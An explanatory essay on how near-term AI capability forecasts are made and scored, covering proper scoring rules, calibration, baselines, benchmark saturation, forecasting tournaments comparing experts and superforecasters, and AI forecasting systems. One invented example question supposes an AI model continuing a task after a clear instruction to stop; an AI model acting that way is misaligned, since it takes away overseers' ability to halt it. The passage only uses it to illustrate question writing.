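# Sources of Insight for Forecasting Near-Term AI Capabilities

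## What a near-term AI forecast is and how its accuracy is scored

A near-term AI forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do within the next few months to about three years. Governments use these forecasts to decide which dangers to prepare for, companies to decide what to build, and safety researchers to decide which work is most urgent. The people who make them include professional forecasters with a record of predicting elections and wars, AI researchers, members of standing expert panels, and people who follow the field closely. Others chart AI systems' scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), count computer chips, work inside the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), or work in fields that AI has begun to enter, such as mathematics and biology.

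People who forecast AI progress often disagree, and a reader has to decide whom to believe. For example, a chip analyst might expect a big leap next year because hardware orders are enormous, while a researcher at a lab might expect modest gains because the last few experiments went badly. A professional forecaster who has never trained a model might think the trend of the past two years will probably continue.

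*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, points out that AI researchers know the subject but not forecasting, while the reverse is true of superforecasters. These are people picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. For the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, the review finds no empirical basis for weighting one kind of knowledge against the other, since nobody has a track record of predicting an event that happens only once. Forecasters are easier to compare on next year's AI because their forecasts can be checked when the year ends, though the checking takes some care.

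### Capabilities, inputs and effects

The three people above may not disagree at all. The chip analyst is forecasting an input, either compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) or the money that pays for it. The lab researcher is forecasting a capability, which is what a system can do when tested. An economist who joined them would probably forecast an effect, such as jobs lost or output gained, which also depends on adoption, the extent to which people and firms use the system.

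Sarma and colleagues distinguish much the same stages, in which a capability first exists somewhere, then firms build it into products and workflows, and then society measurably changes. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. The gaps between stages vary a great deal. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first use of electric power by two to four decades, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Adoption also has its own stages. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion by the driverless-taxi firm, and they come months apart.

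Inputs such as compute are attractive to forecast because outsiders can count them, at least in part. But companies often keep the figures private, and the amount of compute does not determine what a model can do. An accurate forecast of chip shipments should therefore count toward a forecaster's record on chip shipments. Whether it also counts toward their record on capabilities depends on a claim about how shipments translate into capabilities, which needs to be tested separately.

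The word "capability" is also ambiguous. A new ability is likely to exist within the company that developed it for some time before outsiders can try it. The forecast "AI will do this by December" may then be true on one reading and false on another, unless the forecaster has said whether an unreleased model counts.

### Questions that can be settled

In forecasting, resolution means settling a question by a stated source and rule. Much of the skill in forecasting goes into writing questions that will resolve. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the large public forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends a test that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened.

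Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test. The clairvoyant can see every AI system of the next three years in complete detail, but she still can't answer because the question doesn't define "goal" or give a way to tell supplied goals from others. For example, a chess program may try to trap a bishop even though no programmer wrote down that goal, and it is unclear whether this would count.

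The advice for such cases is to ask about specific, testable propositions instead. An invented replacement is: "Before 1 January 2028, will the UK AI Security Institute publish a test in which an AI model on public sale continues a task after a clear instruction to stop, in at least 5% of trials?" This question has a source, a date, a threshold and a population of models. However, a tester might tell the model beforehand to ignore the instruction to stop, and the question would then resolve "yes" without anyone learning anything. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" among common failures, and this looks like one. The institute might also stop publishing such tests, so the question needs a fallback.

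The new question, however, covers only a small part of the original worry, so a forecaster can be right about it and still be quite wrong about whether AI systems acquire goals of their own. Asking several narrow questions on the same theme covers some of what a single one misses.

Even carefully worded questions sometimes have to be annulled. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the share of Metaculus questions that are annulled at about 8%. They also hired an expert forecaster to check 100 questions written by their own AI system. Three had to be annulled, one of them because a US government shutdown had halted data collection.

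### Scoring a probability

Once a sound question has been resolved, the crudest way to score a forecaster is to count a hit whenever the outcome she considered more likely happened. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that such a rule cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the cut-off. A forecast of 51% gets the same score as one of 99%. Forecasters therefore use rules that depend on the exact probability.

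The most common is the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability, and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Saying 50% always earns 0.25. The other common rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

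A perfect forecast also scores zero under this rule, and any other forecast scores below zero. Many authors reverse the sign so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the first rule to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 sought a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs.

Why can she not play it? Suppose she believes that the chance is q but announces p. By her own lights, she should expect a Brier score of

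q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on the probability she announces. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so any departure from her real belief worsens her expected score. The log score works the same way. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q again. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

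Now take an invented question about next year's AI, on which forecaster A says 70% and forecaster B says 95%.

| | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Log score, if it happens | Log score, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| B (95%) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |

If the event happens, B gets a better score than A, but that is only weak evidence that B is the better forecaster. By the formula above, the forecaster whose probability is closer to the true chance has the better expected Brier score. B therefore has the better expected score only if the true chance exceeds 82.5%, the midpoint between 70% and 95%. If the true chance is 75%, B is the worse forecaster but will still get the better score three times out of four.

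The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Under it, B has the better expected score only if the true chance is above about 85.4%. If the true chance is 84%, B is the better forecaster by Brier score but the worse one by log score, and adding more questions of the same kind would not change that. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules all rank a perfectly informed forecaster best but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with infinite data. Every real forecaster is imperfect, so a claim that one group beat another should specify the scoring rule.

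The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) observes. This also makes the score sensitive to errors in how questions are resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a constant share of questions resolve wrongly, a forecaster can improve her log score by keeping her probabilities away from 0 and 1, even when she believes something more extreme.

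### Calibration and numerical forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Evaluators measure calibration by grouping her forecasts by probability and comparing each group's probability with how often its events happened. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much about the events she forecasts.

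Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal election in which forecasters are asked, for each of a hundred cardinals, "Will this man become Pope?" One forecaster answers 1% every time. Exactly one cardinal wins, so her calibration is perfect. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of her five 10% forecasts comes true, a rate of 20%, so her calibration is worse. Yet her forecasts are more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next Pope will be. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099, but the difference is small.

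Many AI forecasts are numbers instead of probabilities: a benchmark score next December, say, or the cost of a training run. If a forecaster gives only a single number, one can measure how far off it was. If she gives a range and calls it an 80% interval, one can check whether about 80% of her intervals contain the answer. And if she gives a full distribution, the usual rule is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It takes every possible threshold x, computes the Brier score of her implied forecast that the answer will be at most x, and adds all of these up by integration:

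CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gives to an answer of x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the actual answer y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and lower is better.

Suppose a model scores 85% on a benchmark. A forecaster who predicted exactly 70% gets a CRPS of 15, the distance between the forecast and the result. One who spread her probability evenly from 60% to 80% gets 11.7, and one who spread it evenly from 50% to 90% gets 9.0. Lower is better, so although all three had the same best guess, the third did best because she expressed the most uncertainty. If the result had been 70%, the ranking would have been reversed.

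A forecast's score also depends on the scale used to measure error. Some measures of AI grow by repeated doubling, and a forecast of 8 hours when the true value was 16 can be scored as off by eight hours or by one doubling. If errors are counted in hours over several years, those on the latest and largest values can outweigh all the earlier ones.

### Baselines and crowds

Whether a Brier score of 0.10 is good depends on the questions. A forecaster who knows only how often a kind of event happens, and states that rate b every time, can expect a score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. Paleka and colleagues work out the effect on a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin-flip questions scores 0.125. One who knows only the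 base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin-flip questions gets the better overall score, about 0.10, even though the first may be the person to consult about sudden breakthroughs.

The remedy is to compare each forecaster with a baseline on the same questions. A baseline is a simple rule that needs no expertise, and the two usual ones are "no change" and "the trend continues". These rules can be hard to beat. In a large 2022 tournament, individual forecasters beat neither rule on the first questions to resolve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI capabilities have been changing fast, so "no change" is easy to beat, and the baseline an expert ought to beat is "the trend continues".

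Where a prediction market exists, its price is a third and tougher baseline. ForecastBench, a running test of AI systems and people on questions about future events, draws some of its questions from markets and public forecasting platforms. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) took the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and compared those with enough resolved market questions against the price that came with each question. Of these, 442 did worse than the price. None beat it after a correction for running 527 tests at once. Without that correction, 527 tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 26 winners by luck even if no forecaster had an edge.

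A simple way to get a better forecast is to ask many people and take the median, the middle value. On any single yes-or-no question, the median beats only the half of the panel that leaned further toward the wrong answer. But over a hundred questions, hardly anybody leans the right way every time. Different members are badly wrong on different questions, and these large errors hurt their scores heavily because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error. The median is never among the worst forecasts, so it usually finishes ahead of most of the panel.

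For the mean there is an exact statement. The crowd's Brier score equals the average score of its members minus the variance of their forecasts:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − variance of pᵢ

The more the members differ, the more the crowd gains over its average member. In the 2022 tournament, the median improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain. By the same formula, the crowd gains almost nothing when everyone holds the same mistaken view, because the variance is near zero. If a panel's members all fail to foresee the same advance in AI, their median forecast will miss it too.

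### Why records on AI are hard to read

These scoring methods work well for weather forecasters, who get a new outcome every day, but AI forecasters get few outcomes. Bosse and colleagues remark that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one, because each outcome shows only whether the event happened, not how likely it was. By a rough calculation, if the true chance is 70% each time, a forecaster who says 70% needs about 230 independent questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 60%. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions on all subjects, and 38 of them had resolved when the institute published its first results. On a record of that size, a small gap between two groups of forecasters is not evidence that they are equally good, and it is only weak evidence that one is better.

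Correlation between questions makes matters worse. If A and B answer ten independent questions, each with a true chance of exactly 70%, A is right and B is overconfident, but B still scores better about 15% of the time. If the questions instead concern ten benchmarks, and one new training method will raise the scores on all of them if it works and on none if it doesn't, B scores better 70% of the time, exactly as with a single question. Ten such benchmarks are much closer to one observation than to ten. For n outcomes with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the textbook formula gives n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) effective observations, so ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8.

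Scores on real benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. This figure should not go directly into the formula because it measures correlation between model rankings, not forecasters' errors. Epoch also warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores and offers two explanations: either one underlying ability drives progress on all the benchmarks, or developers pay for progress in each area separately but at the same time. Someone scoring forecasts would see a similar pattern in either case while investment continues. In the second case, a fall in investment would also slow progress across the benchmarks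 together.

Questions with shared outcomes also distort forecasting contests. A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters their best expected score, but it does not guarantee that they finish first. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) gives a simple example in which a forecaster believes 50% and knows that her rivals will say 10% and 90%. She cannot win a one-question contest by reporting her belief. When many questions depend on one hidden event, the best way to finish first is to guess that event and answer every question as if it were certain. One contest winner, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, admitted to having structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning". The same effect can appear without anyone intending it. Among two hundred people with different hunches about AI, a few will have confidently predicted what happened, and they will rank highest.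 *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) estimates that with ten questions and two hundred forecasters, the top three places may depend as much on luck as on skill.

Scores also depend on who picks the questions. Forecasters who choose their own can choose easy ones, and organisers can distort scores even with good intentions. Suppose that only a fifth of the events on a long list come true, and an organiser who knows the results picks equal numbers of events that did and did not happen, for balance. A forecaster who correctly gives every event on the list a 20% chance now scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by someone who always says 50%. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) derives a similar result for tests that pick events so that their true chances are evenly spread. Reweighting the paper's scores to correct for selection within each set of questions hardly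 changed the ranking of models, so the problem is not always large, but each test has to be checked for it.

Questions are also selected by topic. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulated, 3,353 concerned security and defence and 259 science and technology, so a high score on that set is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Among questions that do concern AI, Epoch AI suspects that the benchmarks that attract attention tend to be ones the best models still do badly on. Questions about those benchmarks cover the areas where AI is weakest and has the most room to improve.

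The answers to forecasting questions often come from interested parties. Developers decide which scores to publish, when, and under what conditions. Sarma and colleagues report that developers frequently use non-standard prompting and that outside testers often get substantially lower scores. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the model it released. A question that doesn't specify whose measurement counts may therefore resolve either way for the same model, and a result published after the deadline can cause a good forecast to be scored as wrong.

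*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record on a selection of 62 AI systems as of August 2026. The record lacked training compute estimates for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers do not release the models themselves), including every one from 2026. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Only seven systems had both a time horizon and a compute estimate, so only those seven can be used to test whether compute predicts time horizon. The research institute METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit through a single programme, so an error in its methods would affect most of the record. METR's test has also changed. Among seven systems measured on both the old and new versions, a doubling on the old one went with a rise of about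 2.3 times on the new. A forecaster who had the old version in mind could therefore be wrong on the new one despite judging the models correctly.

Finally, benchmarks wear out. Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart, and according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most get there within years or even months. Their model of a benchmark score makes the mechanism plain:

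score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α measures how sharply scores respond, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%. For a model that starts three units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises the score only from 95% to 98%. MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, followed this pattern. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 compared with roughly 90% for human experts, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s. Two people who forecast 88% might have had quite different expectations of what such a model could do, and the benchmark result could not be used to tell which of them was right.

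Ho and colleagues try to solve this by fitting 179 models and 38 benchmarks to a single scale, so that a new test can measure progress once an old one no longer does. But the curve is also flat at the bottom. Most models still score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, which next year's forecasts depend on, so the difficulty of those tests is uncertain and, the team thinks, probably overestimated.

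## Superforecasters and AI experts in forecasting tournaments

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the crowd's combined forecasts. They showed no overall bias, but when Prieto separated the questions by type, he found two biases that had cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in compute and in the number of machine-learning papers.

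Prieto is rightly wary of concluding that AI improves faster than people expect while the hardware behind it grows more slowly. One compute measure was the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the fastest have no GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI models. The number of papers posted in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions were much more closely related to what AI systems can do, and the crowd was too pessimistic on those.

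The crowd was not very accurate either. Metaculus used a version of the log score in which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all numerical questions on the site. In a smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77. That might mean forecasting practice and subject knowledge work well together, but the series had only 11 resolved numerical questions, and they differed from the questions above.

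### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group built MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021 he started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by the end of June in each of the next four years.

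Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. They predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Scores on a video benchmark rose somewhat faster than predicted, and scores on a test of robustness to images altered to fool the system rose somewhat more slowly.

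The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic about AI.

Steinhardt considers whether the forecasters did a poor job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may have hurt them on MMLU. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety worked without that limit, and Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

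Steinhardt thinks the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. Nobody had recorded researchers' predictions in advance, so his evidence is indirect. When the forecasters predicted in 2021 that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2025, he found this surprisingly high, even though he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

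The forecasters ranked differently a year later. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares the forecasts Steinhardt published in July 2022 with the results for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd had given similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

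The MMLU question is a good example of what a researcher can add. In the summer of 2022, the median forecast on Hypermind was 72.5%. Steinhardt publicly pointed out that this was probably too low, since combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. Nobody had published that score, so a forecaster extrapolating from published results would have started too low. Steinhardt identified most of the sources of improvement, including larger models, but forgot that developers would also train them on more data.

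Steinhardt's overall ranking put himself and the Metaculus crowd roughly level at the top. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came next, followed by that tournament's superforecasters and then the Hypermind forecasters. The experts' and superforecasters' places were provisional because they had made forecasts for 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt compared their forecasts with what Metaculus expected for 2024 as of August 2023. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results above her 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts, the figures were 15% and 30%.

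All of this evidence comes from two benchmarks whose scores rose together. Steinhardt is also an unusual researcher, because he teaches forecasting and had just watched a year of forecasts fail. He attributes the experts' improvement partly to the fact that people who register forecasts are more likely to be good at forecasting. He also says that his low opinion of experts in 2022 came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal and carried small rewards for accuracy. The same researcher may therefore forecast better when asked to write down a probability distribution than in casual conversation.

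### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Before 2022 there was little good evidence on whether generalist forecasters beat experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier studies, found surprisingly few that compared the two groups. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, a tournament covering AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

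The tournament had 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those two numbers must be swapped, because the post's tables show 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. Participants could also win prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

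In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these questions concerned well-known tests of AI: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading test on long passages), and winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

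| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts' forecasts were better on all four, but still poor. A government that had planned around the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad result would have been about as surprised by it as one that had planned around the superforecasters' 2.3%.

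How much better the experts did on the Olympiad question depends on the scoring rule. These are the scores for both groups, along with what they would have earned if no AI system had reached gold by then:

| | Brier, gold | Brier, no gold | Log score, gold | Log score, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (8.6%) | 0.835 | 0.007 | −2.45 | −0.09 |
| Superforecasters (2.3%) | 0.955 | 0.001 | −3.77 | −0.02 |

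The experts' penalty is only about an eighth smaller than the superforecasters' under the Brier rule, but about a third smaller under the log rule. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, and a forecaster who gives less than 10% to something that happens is already close to that maximum. The log score has no maximum, and the gap between two forecasters' scores depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, here 3.7. The log score seems the better guide for someone who wants warning of surprises, because it distinguishes more sharply between a forecaster who gave an event a 1 in 12 chance and one who gave it a 1 in 43 chance.

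The two rules agree much more closely on how long the experts' lead would last. If the experts went on to give 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3% to other events, and none of them happened, the superforecasters would gain a little on each one. They would catch up after about 17 events under the Brier rule and about 20 under the log rule. So the experts' higher probability was the better one if at least about one in twenty events of this kind happens.

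A reader can also use the ratios in the table to estimate how much the results should shift her trust. If she began with no view on which group understood AI progress better, the Olympiad result alone would move her to odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes were independent, and all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to a single observation, the odds are closer to 3 to 1, which is some evidence for the experts but well short of proof.

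Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better in the first round simply because they had heard about Minerva, which came out at about the time those forecasts were due. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. The news came up in the tournament's later debates, where one participant cited Steinhardt's contest and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" But late news cannot fully explain the experts' advantage, because the superforecasters' final probabilities were still lower after months in which they could have read the same papers and had argued with the people who wrote some of them.

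The experts' figures may also understate what some experts knew. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's post had declined to answer the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. If others did the same, the panel's forecasts on such questions left out its best-informed members.

### Why the experts' lead on AI did not show in the overall scores

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. The institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. That gap is about ten times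 the one between the groups of participants.

The four AI outcomes in the table make up only about a tenth of the questions. The rest covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and some other indicators of AI progress. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

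In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, but that progress came only in AI. This is a reason to doubt that the AI experts had special insight. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and the AI experts happened to choose one that took off. The tournament results can't rule this out. Steinhardt's point about Minerva and Chinchilla is evidence against this explanation, because he gave a good, specific technical reason for a higher forecast before the result was known.

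Individual participants also failed to beat the two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a similar result from a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper's reason for expecting AI experts to do better is that, although single breakthroughs are hard to predict, progress in many technologies is regular over longer periods, and experts could use that regularity.

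Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suited simple rules such as predicting "no change". When an unlikely event doesn't happen, "no change" scores almost perfectly, while a forecaster who thinks hard and says 5% does slightly worse. Direct air capture consisted of a few small plants in 2022, and a forecaster who copied the current figure would have done far better than either group's median. A forecaster can beat "no change" only by knowing when something is about to change, and on most of these questions little changed. AI was the main exception, so the rule's success over the whole tournament is little evidence that it works for AI questions.

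The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat predicting no change, and no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend. Taking the median did not correct the AI forecasts because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. Averaging the two groups' probabilities for the Olympiad gives 5.5%, which was still far too low. Adding more forecasters probably would not have helped. Prieto found no relation between the number of forecasters and accuracy in the earlier Metaculus tournament, where each question had 25 to 100 forecasters.

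### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whom to believe about more distant dangers, on which the groups were much further apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Accuracy on the first 38 questions gave no clear reason to favour either side. The institute reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

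One reason is probably that people with very different views of the long run gave similar answers about the short run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the tournament, found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Short-run results cannot distinguish between people who made the same short-run forecasts. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be proved wrong. This would also explain why four months of debate changed neither side's views much. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle who is right about 2100, because an honest forecaster who expects slow change at first and a catastrophe much later would produce the same pattern.

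Another reason is that the disagreement about extinction was only partly about how fast AI would improve. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards. So even if benchmark results had persuaded every superforecaster that AGI was coming, most of the disagreement would have remained. It concerned questions that have little to do with MATH scores, such as whether a powerful AI system would have the means or any reason to kill everyone.

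To reward good judgement about the years after 2030, the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. People who did well at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know how other members think.

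Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would separate the two groups more sharply than the Olympiad did.

### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 AI systems had become serious forecasters. The main comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). It has "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. For the human comparison, the organisers gave each person a random 20 of 200 questions and combined the answers, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language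 Models* (2025).

In July 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten published a post titled *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, responded with its own results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses language models to break each question into smaller ones and search for recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no identified system had done before.

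"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether it could reject the hypothesis that a system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and for Cassi the result was far from a rejection (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is also too high to reject equality, but these systems could plausibly be somewhat less accurate. The institute acknowledges this limitation and a larger one. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so comparing them with a 2026 system requires a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

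Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly. It has a commercial interest, but several of its arguments in *Not So Fast* are sound. The superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomised research in which teams consistently beat individuals. A system that matches superforecasters working alone may therefore still be less accurate than superforecasters working as they usually do.

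The institute also doubts that the market questions require much judgement. For example, a program could use a sports database to estimate whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market, having earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. No one has shown that Cassi's system does this. But the suspicion is reasonable, because a system can easily look like a good forecaster by copying a good price, and Dominus found that no forecaster on ForecastBench reliably beat the price.

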